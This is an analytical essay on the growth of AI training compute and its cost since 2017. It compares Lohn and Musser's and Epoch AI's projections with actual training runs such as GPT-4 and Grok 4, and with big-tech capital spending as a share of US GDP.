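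There is good evidence that these engineering problems existed, but nobody has measured how much they slowed growth. They were clearly not a fixed limit. Google's language model PaLM, presented in April 2022, used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-3, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). The increase from GPT-3 to PaLM amounts to three doublings in 22 months, which is much slower than OpenAI's trend but much faster than the growth between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3.

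The third explanation is that companies did not want to pay. The cost estimates that Sevilla and colleagues collected fell from $35 million for AlphaGo Zero to $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These estimates are rough, and the one for AlphaGo Zero may be four times too high, but they do not show budgets growing tenfold a year. The largest technology companies could have paid far more, but Pesenti's remark in 2019 that nobody could afford a nine-figure experiment suggests that at least one of them did not intend to.

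A commenter on Lyzhov's post attributed such reluctance to the fact that nobody had yet shown what revenue would repay the first $5 million to $12 million. The commenter said a still larger model would need either a product to pay for it or an experiment in which size mattered.

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) also attributes the slowdown to poor returns. On one programming test, raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million would increase the share of problems solved from about 64% to 74%, and even a trillion-dollar model would reach only 91%. These returns are a reason to hesitate before spending more, but they diminish smoothly at every scale, so they don't explain why growth slowed in 2018 rather than earlier or later. The figures also come from OpenAI's work on GPT-4, years after the slowdown began.

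Low spending fits both the second explanation and the third. A company that can't make good use of ten times as many chips won't buy them, and neither will a company that could use them but doesn't think the result is worth the money. Hernandez and Brown had kept spending and parallelization together for much the same reason. The evidence rules out a ceiling set by what companies had available, because runs stopped growing at less than a thousandth of Carey's figure.

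Sevilla and colleagues mention two other possible explanations, which fit the dates or the numbers less well. The first is the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price. The shortage may have delayed the successors to GPT-3, but growth had already been nearly flat for more than two years. The second is that companies may have trained large models in secret. A secret model at the top of Cotra's range, eight times the size of AlphaStar, would have come fairly close to Lohn and Musser's line in 2020, but it would still have been about 90 times too small for the line that starts from AlphaGo Zero.

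### The rate since 2020

Growth picked up again after GPT-3, but not to the old rate. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval for yearly growth is fourfold to sixfold, well below the 11.5-fold of OpenAI's trend.

This rate covers a period when language models were already the largest systems in the field. Their training compute grew much faster, 9.5-fold a year, when measured from the invention of the transformer in 2017 to May 2024. Epoch AI attributes the difference to language models starting out small and growing quickly until they caught up with the largest game-playing programs around 2020. After that, the largest language models grew about fivefold a year.

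GPT-4's estimated training compute fits the slower rate. Starting from GPT-3, growth of four- to fivefold a year gives 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. A 3.4-month doubling gives 2.9 × 10^26, so even a forecaster who had ignored AlphaGo Zero and restarted OpenAI's trend from GPT-3 would have been about 15 times too high within three years.

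The largest training run that Epoch AI lists was for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, a run of that size would have taken place in early 2021.

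## Two recalculations in 2022: Georgetown's comparison with US GDP and a rerun of Carey's method

By January 2022 the largest training runs were far behind the 3.4-month doubling. Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown, nevertheless calculated the cost of keeping up with it, and found that a single run would cost more than annual US GDP by June 2026. In March 2022, the researchers who had measured the six-month doubling reran Carey's calculation with their slower rate. Although their spending ceiling was about 1% of GDP, a hundredth of Georgetown's, growth at the slower rate would not reach it until about 2030.

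### From $450 to the whole economy

Lohn and Musser priced compute at Google's cloud rate for TPU v3 chips. At the advertised top speed, the standard rental unit takes 57 hours to perform one petaflop/s-day, which costs about $450 at roughly $8 an hour. Their trend line was at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. By the end of 2021, 19 months later, it had doubled 5.6 times and passed one million, so a training run on the trend line would have cost a little over $450 million.

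They compared this sum with some expensive government projects, at first holding the price of compute constant. Starting from $460 million at the end of 2021 reproduces all their dates.

| Benchmark | Cost | Doublings needed | Date on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | 2.9 | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | 4.8 | May 2023 |
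| One year of the Apollo program, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | 9.9 | October 2024 |
| US GDP | $26 trillion | 15.8 | June 2026 |

For the last row, Lohn and Musser took US GDP in 2019 and let it grow 3% a year, which makes it about $23 trillion at the end of 2021. Growth of 3% is 0.013 orders of magnitude a year, and the formula gives:

log10($23 trillion ÷ $460 million) ÷ (1.06 − 0.013) = 4.70 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 4.5 years

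Four and a half years from the end of 2021 is the end of June 2026.

Lohn and Musser used the comparison with US GDP to show how absurd the trend would become, since nobody would spend all of GDP on one model. They thought even a run as expensive as the search for the Higgs boson was improbable in the near term, so they expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it had not broken already.

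The Apollo benchmark contains a mistake. Lohn and Musser cite Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) for an annual cost of 2.2% of GDP. In Stine's table, 2.2% is Apollo's share of federal spending in its peak year, and its share of GDP is 0.4%. The modern equivalent is about $80 billion, not $450 billion, and the trend would have passed it in February 2024, only eight months before it passed the higher figure.

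By coincidence, $450 billion is about right for the whole Apollo program, which cost $19.4 billion over 14 years, equal to 2.4% of GDP in 1966. That total makes Cotra's figure of 3.6% for the four peak years look even less likely. Stine also puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, so the 1% that Carey allowed for an AI experiment was two and a half times the peak share of either project.

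Lohn and Musser's prices are deliberately low. They assumed that chips always run at full speed, although they put the practical maximum at 30% to 50% of that speed. At their price, GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million, but they thought an outside estimate of $4.6 million was probably more accurate. Raising every cost by that factor of 2.8 brings all the dates forward by five months, so the cost of a training run reaches US GDP in January 2026.

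### What cheaper chips would change

Training compute on the 3.4-month trend doubles seven times in two years. If compute per dollar doubles once in that time, the cost doubles only six times, so it takes about seven-sixths as long to reach a given sum, or 5.2 years instead of 4.5. If compute per dollar doubles every four years, the cost doubles 13 times for every 14 doublings of compute.

| Compute per dollar | Formula, with prices falling from the end of 2021 | Lohn and Musser's date |
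|---|---|---|
| Constant | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Doubles every four years | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Doubles every two years | March 2027 | May 2027 |
| Doubles every year | April 2028 | before the end of the decade |

Their dates are a month or two later than the formula's, which would fit a model where prices start to fall around the beginning of 2021. In either version, a two-year doubling delays the limit by less than a year.

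Lohn and Musser doubted that prices were falling even that fast. Amazon had charged the same for its cloud GPUs since at least 2017, and Google since at least 2019. Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 gave only 5% more operations per dollar than the V100 of 2017. But that comparison uses 32-bit numbers, whereas developers train large models with shorter ones, on which the newest chips were two to three times faster. Cotra counted this gain when she updated her price estimates later in 2022. Lohn and Musser also knew of it, but thought that chipmakers could not shorten the numbers much further without hurting AI performance.

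### Enough chips until the end of 2025

Lohn and Musser also estimated when the trend would run out of chips, regardless of spending. Manufacturers shipped 123 million GPUs in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia's share was 15.23%, equivalent to about 75 million a year. Data centers provided 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assumed that data centers received 37% of its chips, or about 28 million a year. Nvidia had 80% of the market for AI chips in data centers, which puts the total for all manufacturers at 35 million a year.

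If a chip lasts three years, 105 million of them are working at any time. Lohn and Musser imagined a run that uses every one of them for three years, at a speed that researchers had measured on the A100:

105 million × 0.163 petaflop/s × 1,095 days ≈ 19 billion petaflop/s-days

The trend would reach the limit of the chip supply about 14 doublings after the end of 2021, which Georgetown puts at December 2025. At Georgetown's cloud price, the training run would cost $8.6 trillion, a third of US GDP. The trend would therefore reach the chip limit about six months before the cost of a run equaled GDP.

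The estimate is generous in several ways. Data-center chips cost more than gaming chips, so 37% of revenue means far fewer than 37% of units, as Lohn and Musser acknowledge. They also counted chips designed for running finished models, which are poorly suited to training. If the true supply was a tenth of their figure, the limit comes 11 months earlier. A developer also would not wait three years for a model, and a three-month run on all the chips would reach the limit a year sooner. Together, the two corrections put the limit in January 2024.

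An error in the other direction matters just as little. With ten times as many chips, the trend would last until December 2026.

### A run that nobody had made

All these dates are extrapolated from a training run of a million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021, but no such run existed. GPT-3 had already been eight months behind the 3.4-month doubling trend.

By October 2021 the gap was wider. Nvidia's researchers had calculated that a model with a trillion parameters would take 42,000 petaflop/s-days to train. Lohn and Musser noted that even if someone had released such a model that month, it would have been a year behind the trend. According to their trend line, the largest training run should have used about 600,000 petaflop/s-days by then, 14 times as much. They took this as a sign that the slowdown might already have begun.

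If the calculation starts from GPT-3's actual compute instead of the trend line, the projected cost of training reaches US GDP in about March 2027 rather than June 2026. This doesn't affect Georgetown's main conclusion that growth at this rate could not last. But the growth had stopped four years earlier, when training runs cost a few million dollars, and a calculation of when they would cost trillions could not explain why.

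### The advice to policymakers

Lohn and Musser expected future progress to depend more on better algorithms, better hardware and work on particular applications. Their example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. DeepMind trained it for a few weeks on 16 TPUs, probably for tens of thousands of dollars.

Lohn and Musser therefore advised the US government to invest in people instead of trying to outspend its rivals on compute. They recommended that it pay for more education in AI and computer science, issue more H-1B visas (for skilled foreign workers) to AI researchers, and make the country more attractive to them. They also wanted a planned National AI Research Resource to teach researchers to design efficient algorithms and manage large computer systems, as well as giving them compute, because they doubted that it could provide enough compute to keep up with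 the major research centers.

They also worried that a few rich organizations would control the largest models. They wanted policymakers to encourage the owners to give vetted researchers access, except where the danger of misuse was too great.

The calculation alone isn't enough to support the argument for moving away from compute. Compute can't grow more than tenfold a year for long, but it can grow threefold or fivefold a year for much longer and still be a major source of progress. Lohn and Musser expected growth to slow rather than end abruptly. They also pointed out that algorithms had improved far more slowly than compute had grown, which is a reason to doubt that better algorithms could take the place of more compute.

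Their examples of future models show how much room was left for training compute to grow. They estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million. By Epoch AI's estimate, the real GPT-4 used roughly half as much compute. They also described a model with 100 trillion parameters that would occupy 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they considered affordable for a nation-state. That model would need 4.9 million petaflop/s-days, less than the roughly 5.8 million a private company used to train Grok 4.

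The case for giving more researchers access to large models is stronger, because it doesn't depend on growth ending. As training runs become more expensive, fewer organizations can pay for them.

### Carey's method at half the speed

In March 2022, Epoch AI published *Projecting compute trends*, which replaces Carey's 3.5-month doubling time with six months. In its three scenarios, the faster growth lasts about 8, 12 or 18 years before compute returns to the pace of Moore's law.

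Compute that doubles every six months grows by 0.602 orders of magnitude a year. In the slowest scenario, price-performance improves tenfold in 12 years, or 0.083 orders of magnitude a year, so costs grow by the remaining 0.519. Eight years of this growth use up 4.15 orders of magnitude. The other two scenarios add 3 and 6 years for specialized chips. Without those years, they use up 9 × 0.459 = 4.13 and 12 × 0.352 = 4.22 orders of magnitude.

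All three results are close to 4.3, the number of tenfold increases between Carey's $10 million experiment and the $200 billion he thought a government could spend. Putting 4.3 into the formula reproduces Epoch AI's figures.

| Scenario | Time for a tenfold gain in price-performance | Years to use up 4.3 orders of magnitude | Added for specialized chips | Total | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
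| Bearish | 12 years | 8.3 | almost none | 8.3 | 8 |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 9.4 | 3 years | 12.4 | 12 |
| Bullish | 4 years | 12.2 | 6 years | 18.2 | 18 |

Carey's ceiling for a company, $20 billion, would have given about 6, 10 and 15 years. So the rerun uses the government case.

The same starting figure of 4.3 orders of magnitude was still about right in 2022, more than four years after AlphaGo Zero, because the gap between training costs and 1% of US GDP had narrowed so little. At Lohn and Musser's price, PaLM, the record-size language model of April 2022, would have cost $13 million. One percent of US GDP was about $233 billion, or 4.2 orders of magnitude more.

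The allowance for specialized chips is smaller than Carey's. The middle scenario adds three years for them, equivalent to chips 24 times cheaper, and the bullish scenario adds six, equivalent to chips 130 times cheaper. Carey assumed a thousandfold improvement, which would add six to nine years at the slower growth rate.

Epoch AI weighted the bearish scenario at 75%, the middle one at 20% and the bullish one at 5%. These weights were best guesses, and the researchers published their code so that readers could choose others. The weighted average of the three figures is 9.3 years, which puts the end of rapid growth in 2031.

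The large weight on the bearish scenario looks somewhat pessimistic about chips, because Epoch AI's own later figures for GPUs imply a tenfold gain every 7 to 10 years, which is between the bearish and middle scenarios. But its direct measurement of costs supports a similar answer. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of training runs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year between 2009 and 2022. At that rate, costs would take 8.8 years to grow by 4.3 orders of magnitude, and the 90% interval for the rate gives a range of about 8 to 12 years.

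### How the end date enters the projection

Epoch AI used these scenarios to project the compute of the largest training runs through 2080. Growth in the projection does not stop suddenly at the end date, which Epoch AI calls the reversion date. It is a blend of two rates, the recent six-month doubling and a doubling about every 20 months, which is the older pace. The weight on the faster rate in year *t*, with reversion date *R*, is:

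*w* = exp(−(*t* − 2022)² ÷ (2 × (*R* − 2022)²))

The growth rate is then the fast rate raised to the power *w*, multiplied by the slow rate raised to the power 1 − *w*. In 2022 the weight *w* is 1, so compute grows at the fast rate. After that, *w* falls toward zero along one side of a bell curve, more slowly if the reversion date is later. The simulation draws a reversion date and growth rates at random, calculates the path of compute, and repeats this 10,000 times.

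Epoch AI describes *w* as one half at the reversion date, but the formula gives 0.61. *w* reaches one half 18% later, in the middle of 2031 if the reversion date is 2030. This makes the slowdown a little more gradual than described.

| Year | Median projection for the largest run (FLOP) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^25.90 | 10^25.33 to 10^26.14 |
| 2030 | 10^28.67 | 10^26.71 to 10^29.47 |
| 2040 | 10^32.42 | 10^29.27 to 10^34.71 |
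| 2050 | 10^35.26 | 10^31.78 to 10^38.86 |

The researchers compared these paths with Cotra's six estimates of the compute that a transformative model would need. The median path reaches the lowest estimate in August 2030 and the highest in May 2072. It reaches the midpoint, 10^34.36 FLOP, in August 2046, with a 95% interval from June 2039 to July 2060.

The projection does not account for better algorithms, which Cotra expected to halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years. Including that improvement from 2022 onward makes the midpoint earlier, between about 2038 and 2041.

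But the compute projection looks too high after 2030, when nearly all the growth would have to come from cheaper chips. Doubling every 20 months means growing tenfold in 5.5 years, but in the scenario with 75% of the weight, chips take 12 years to improve tenfold. Epoch AI did warn that growth after the limit might be substantially slower than in the past, especially if Moore's law broke down.

The published medians rise almost 700-fold between 2050 and 2060, doubling every 13 months rather than slowing to a doubling every 20 months. The printed formula, starting from the 2025 median with a reversion date of 2031, reaches Cotra's midpoint in about 2056, ten years later than the headline result of 2046. The later date is still inside Epoch AI's interval, but nothing in the published description explains the difference.

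Epoch AI called the results "projections, not predictions", a naive extension of past trends and not a best guess about the future.

### The projection for 2025

The first date in the projection is 2025, for which the median was 8 × 10^25 FLOP (10^25.90) and the top of the range was 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4's training run, the largest of that year on Epoch AI's list, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly six times the median and 3.5 times the top of the range.

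Timing may explain part of the gap. If the projection refers to the start of 2025, its median would have roughly doubled by the time xAI released Grok 4 in July, and the shortfall would be about threefold. The estimate for Grok 4 is also quite uncertain, because Epoch AI based it largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Epoch AI's estimate for another 2025 model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, is 1.5 × 10^26, just above the range, but Epoch AI labels it speculative.

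An error of three- to sixfold is small compared with the errors other growth rates would have produced. Between PaLM in April 2022 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the record for training compute rose 200-fold, doubling every 5.1 months, so the six-month rate was a little too slow. In 2022 there was a good argument for an even slower rate, because the training compute of the largest systems had doubled only every 8.7 months since AlphaZero. Extending that rate from PaLM gives 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP by July 2025, a ninth of what Grok 4 used.

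Lohn and Musser's line reaches 5 × 10^29 FLOP in July 2025, about a thousand times the compute used to train Grok 4. A run of that size would have cost about $2.6 trillion by then, according to their figures. They had not predicted that anyone would follow the line.

### Why the lower ceiling gave the later date

The two calculations differ in their ceilings, starting costs, chip prices and growth rates. Replacing Georgetown's values one at a time with those from Epoch AI's bearish scenario moves Georgetown's date to the date in that scenario.

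| Change, added to those above it | Date at which spending reaches the ceiling |
|---|---|
| None: Lohn and Musser's calculation with all of US GDP as the ceiling | June 2026 |
| Lower the ceiling to 1% of GDP | July 2024 |
| Start from a run of $11.5 million instead of $460 million, with the ceiling fixed at $230 billion | January 2026 |
| Let price-performance improve tenfold in 12 years | May 2026 |
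| Slow the doubling time from 3.4 months to six | April 2030 |

Cutting the ceiling by a factor of 100 brings the date forward by less than two years, while lengthening the doubling time by a factor of only 1.8 pushes it back by almost four. Lohn and Musser could therefore be wrong by a factor of 5.5 about Apollo, or ten about the supply of chips, without much effect on their answer. It depended much more on the growth rate they assumed, which the largest training runs no longer followed.

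The ceiling matters more when growth is slower. The table below keeps Carey's 4.3 orders of magnitude and assumes that price-performance improves tenfold in 12 years.

| Doubling time of compute | Years until the limit | Years added by a ceiling ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 months | 15.5 | 3.6 |

If training compute doubled every ten months and chips improved tenfold every four years, most of the growth would come from cheaper compute. Spending would then take 39 years to reach the limit, and a tenfold error in the limit would change that estimate by nine years.

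## Actual spending up to 2026 compared with the assumed ceilings

The most expensive training run on Epoch AI's list, for Grok 4, cost about $500 million in 2025. That is half of what Cotra expected for the year and a fortieth of what Carey thought a company could pay for one experiment, but five times the smallest sum that Pesenti said nobody could afford. Total spending was much higher, as the five US companies that account for most investment in AI infrastructure spent more than 1% of US GDP on data centers and other lasting assets in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026.

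### What the largest runs cost

For each final run, Epoch AI estimates how much value the hardware lost during training and adds the cost of energy. The table shows the successive records since AlphaGo Zero, in 2023 dollars.

| Model | Published | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | $600,000 |
| OpenAI Five (plays the video game Dota 2) | December 2019 | $4 million |
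| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | $5 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | $50 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $500 million |

The record training cost barely rose for three years after OpenAI Five, then rose eightfold with GPT-4 and tenfold with Grok 4. AlphaGo Zero cost far less than Carey's starting figure of $10 million, although that figure included earlier experiments and was based partly on the price of buying the hardware. Starting from $600,000 would have made Carey's limits fall 1.3 to 1.6 years later.

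Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which rented for about $2 an hour, for a total of $490 million. Adding the chips' loss of value to the cost of power gives the same total. Electricity was a small part of it. The run used 310 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $25 million to $62 million at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

GPT-4.5 isn't on the list, but Epoch AI gives ranges for its training: 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12:

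63,000 × 122 × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The run would have cost $130 million if all three numbers were at the low end and $1.2 billion if all three were at the high end. It therefore almost certainly cost between $100 million and $1 billion, with a small chance that it cost more.

Epoch AI publishes two growth rates for training costs, 2.4-fold a year on the page with the list of models and 3.5-fold in the November 2026 edition of *Trends in AI*. Much of the difference comes from where the trend starts. The record cost grew 2.4-fold a year from AlphaGo Zero or OpenAI Five to Grok 4, and 2.9-fold a year from GPT-3, which cost $2 million by the same method, to Grok 4. A trend that begins in 2020 leaves out AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five, which were so expensive for their time that including them lowers the measured growth rate. Both published rates are far below the six- to ninefold yearly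 growth in Carey's calculation.

### How close one run has come to the ceilings

The last column below extrapolates from Grok 4's training cost at both of Epoch AI's growth rates. It shows the remaining distance to the ceilings and is not a forecast, since many forecasters expect the growth to slow.

| Limit or forecast | Amount | Grok 4's cost relative to it | Date reached at 3.5-fold and 2.4-fold growth |
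|---|---|---|---|
| Pesenti, nine figures | $100 million | 5 times | already passed |
| Superforecasters' median for 2050 | $300 million | 1.7 times | already passed |
| Cotra's forecast for 2025 | $1 billion | 1/2 | January to April 2026 |
| Carey, a company | $20 billion | 1/40 | June 2028 to September 2029 |
| Carey, the US government | $200 billion | 1/400 | April 2030 to May 2032 |
| OpenAI, the world's hardware budget in 2018 | $1 trillion | 1/2,000 | August 2031 to March 2034 |

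Spending passed Pesenti's limit within about five years. The purchase price of the hardware used to train GPT-4, $800 million, had already passed it, but the value of the hardware used up by the training run had not. The superforecasters in Hadshar's comparison did worse, because a training run in 2025 cost more than they expected the largest one to cost in 2050.

Cotra's forecast is the easiest to check because it and the first estimate for Grok 4 both cover the rental cost of a single final run. The forecast was too high by a factor of two, and by slightly more after adjusting for inflation, because Cotra used 2020 dollars. At the measured growth rates, that is an error of seven to ten months.

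Cotra's forecast was even closer on the amount of compute. She expected $1 billion to buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26. Her errors nearly canceled out because xAI spent half as much as she expected but got about 2.5 times as much compute per dollar. Her 2022 correction to compute prices was too large. It implied that a dollar would buy 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025, but xAI got about 10^18.

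Carey's ceilings are harder to compare with Grok 4 because they cover a whole experiment, including the work before the final run. If the whole project used up to four times as much compute as the final run, as Cottier and colleagues found for earlier models, Grok 4 cost up to $2 billion. Even that upper figure is only a tenth of the limit for a company, which, by Carey's calculation, companies would have reached by 2022 at the latest.

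### Total spending passes 1% of GDP

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The 2026 figures are mostly the companies' own forecasts as of June. Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figures themselves because no company had given formal guidance for that year.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Share of US GDP |
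|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026, the sum Carey thought the US government could spend on one experiment. Alphabet planned to spend $180 billion and Microsoft about $175 billion.

These totals partly overstate AI spending, because they include Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud computing and compare worldwide investment with one country's GDP. Subtracting the $155 billion that the companies spent in 2022, before the boom, leaves $226 billion in 2025 and $600 billion in 2026, or 0.7% and 1.9% of GDP. The totals also omit xAI and four smaller cloud companies, which spent about $38 billion in 2025. With these included, the increase since 2022 was still below 1% of GDP in 2025 but is well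 above 1% in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a higher worldwide total, with AI capital expenditure approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion, about 3% of US GDP.

Amodei and Hernandez gave the same figure in 2018 for the world's yearly spending on all computer hardware, which they thought set an absolute limit on training runs. AI investment alone, including buildings and power equipment, has nearly reached that amount. A limit based on the size of an industry can rise a lot if AI makes the industry grow.

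### Why one run costs so much less

One reason is that most of these chips never train a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used only 10% to 15%. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, which rents much of it to other companies. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Companies such as OpenAI also rent chips from the companies that bought them, so adding their compute bills to capital expenditure would count the same hardware twice.

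Companies that train leading models also use their chips to serve users and run experiments. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $2 billion of it on inference and $5 billion on research and training. Its largest training run, GPT-4.5, cost about $400 million, or 6% of the total. Treating the whole compute budget as the cost of that run would overstate the cost by a factor of 18.

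The other $4.6 billion of research spending went mainly to experiments, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs of all the models OpenAI released from that year's work used 9.6% of its research compute. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they found shares of 12.3% and 22.6%. Companies that can copy methods from the leaders might need fewer experiments, which would explain MiniMax's higher share, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

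The share can also change quickly. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. If OpenAI's largest run took 6% of the $50 billion that it planned to spend on compute in 2026, the run would cost $3 billion, but what happened in 2025 is a reason not to assume that share.

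Even a company that used all its chips for one run would not spend its whole capital budget on it, because chips last for years and a run takes months. The cost of a one-gigawatt data center shows how much this matters. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The model behind this estimate spreads the cost of construction over the life of the equipment and includes the cost of financing, which brings the total to $8.5 billion a year. A run that occupied the whole site for three months would therefore cost:

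$8.5 billion ÷ 4 ≈ $2.1 billion

This would rise to about $3.3 billion if the servers lasted only three years and fall to under $2 billion if they lasted seven. The cost per gigawatt also depends on which power is counted. The $38 billion is for a site whose servers can draw a gigawatt. Another estimate by Epoch AI gives $44 billion for such a site, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of the facility's total power, part of which goes to cooling and other overheads.

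If the five companies spent all $755 billion of their 2026 capital expenditure on data centers at $38 billion a gigawatt, they would add about 20 gigawatts of capacity. A three-month training run by one developer using all of it would cost about $42 billion, or 0.13% of US GDP. A three-month run costing 1% of GDP would need almost 150 gigawatts, whereas OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

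For a government that builds a dedicated site and has no further use for it, however, the whole purchase counts as the cost of the project. Counted this way, a one-gigawatt site already costs almost twice Carey's ceiling for a company. Carey and Cotra both made comparisons with the Manhattan Project that counted spending in this way, but Cotra applied the resulting 1% to the cost of renting hardware for a run. A developer whose run reached her cap would have to buy hardware worth several times the cap, unless it could rent the hardware.

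### The ceilings for companies moved

Carey based the $20 billion ceiling on what Amazon and Google spent on research in 2017. By 2026, Amazon's planned capital expenditure was nine times its 2017 research budget, and Alphabet's was eleven times Google's. Capital expenditure and research are separate items in a company's accounts, but companies now pay for larger training runs mostly by building data centers or renting space in them.

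Carey's calculation did not include the companies with the fastest-growing budgets. Anthropic, founded in 2021, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, a yearly rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI's compute bill rose from about $7 billion in 2024 to $16 billion in 2025. Each company's yearly spending on compute, which covers more than one experiment, is now higher than what Carey thought Amazon or Google could spend on a single experiment.

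A developer also doesn't have to pay for its hardware in advance. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's financing describes institutional investors who lend the money for chips and data centers in return for promised long-term payments from the company. Google and the chip designer Broadcom, which benefit from the sales, make those payments more dependable. Anthropic's spending limit therefore depends more on what lenders expect it to earn than on the cash it has today.

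But the companies that own most of the data centers now have much less room to increase their spending. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the capital expenditure of the five largest builders was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares to keep building at the same pace. Cotra had included borrowing as well as cash when estimating what a company could spend. Carey's research budgets did not include borrowing, which is partly why they became outdated so quickly.

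Training costs would take 1.8 to 2.6 years longer to reach a ceiling ten times higher at their measured growth rate, but little more than a year longer at the faster rate Carey assumed.

### Why the megaproject shares disagree

The ceilings for governments were based on spending on the Manhattan Project and Apollo, not on company budgets. Authors give very different figures for the two projects, mainly because they measured different things.

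| Project | Share of GDP | Who gives it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 0.4% | Stine, Epoch AI | the peak year |
| Manhattan | nearly 1% | Carey | three years of spending, divided by one year's GDP |
| Manhattan | 1.7% | Cotra | five years of spending, as a share of one year's GDP |
| Apollo | 0.4% | Stine | the program alone, in its peak year |
| Apollo | 0.55% | Carey | all of NASA in 1966 |
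| Apollo | 0.8% | Epoch AI | all of NASA at the peak of the program |
| Apollo | 2.2% | Lohn and Musser | the program's share of federal spending, mistaken for a share of GDP |
| Apollo | 3.6% | Cotra | four peak years, as a share of one year's GDP |

The Manhattan Project figures of 0.4% and 1% of GDP differ because the first covers one year and the second covers three. Spending was 0.4% of GDP in the best-funded year and less in the others, which adds up to nearly 1% over three years. Cotra's 1.7% is harder to explain this way. Over five years it averages 0.34% a year, which would require spending close to the 0.4% peak in almost every year, and the project started small.

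For Apollo, Stine counts only the moon program, while Carey and Epoch AI both count the whole of NASA. Carey and Epoch AI still give different shares of GDP, so they must have used different spending figures. Carey's share comes from a budget of $4.5 billion and a GDP of $815 billion, whereas Epoch AI's 0.8% of that GDP would be $6.5 billion. NASA's spending in 1966 is usually given as $5.9 billion, or 0.7% of GDP, which suggests that Carey's figure was too low and Epoch AI's a little high.

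On the strictest comparison, which counts only each project's own cost in its most expensive year, both come to 0.4%. In 2026 that would be about $126 billion, while the mistaken 2.2% would be $693 billion. At their measured growth rate, training costs would take 16 to 23 months to rise from the lower sum to the higher one.

The five companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026 is 2.4% of GDP, six times the peak of either government project. The entire 14-year Apollo program cost the same share of 1966 GDP. The two projects were a poor guide to how much an economy would invest in AI, probably because investors expect AI to earn the money back. Wachter and Wachter compare the AI boom with the telecommunications investment of the late 1990s, which was also private and peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. This spending does not contradict the 1% cap on a single training run, since Grok 4 cost about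 one six-hundredth of that cap.

### Was Cotra right about spending?

In 2025 John Crox compared Epoch AI's measurements with the assumptions made by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who had built on her model. In February 2026 Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten used the comparison to explain why Cotra's median date for TAI now looked about 20 years too late. He concluded that she had been close on spending and the price of compute but badly wrong about algorithms. She had assumed that better algorithms made training about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured improvement was 200%, a factor of three.

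The verdict is fair for the level of spending in 2025, because Cotra was wrong by a factor of only two and the superforecasters by a factor of more than ten. But her starting point was too low, since she took AlphaStar's $1 million as the record in 2020, when OpenAI Five had already cost $4 million by Epoch AI's estimate. She therefore expected the record to grow a thousandfold in five years, and it grew 125-fold.

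Alexander also credits Cotra and Davidson with more or less predicting the construction of giant data centers. That goes too far in Cotra's case, because she forecast the cost of a single training run. Most data center spending pays for other things, so a forecast of $1 billion for a training run implies very little about whether companies will invest $381 billion.

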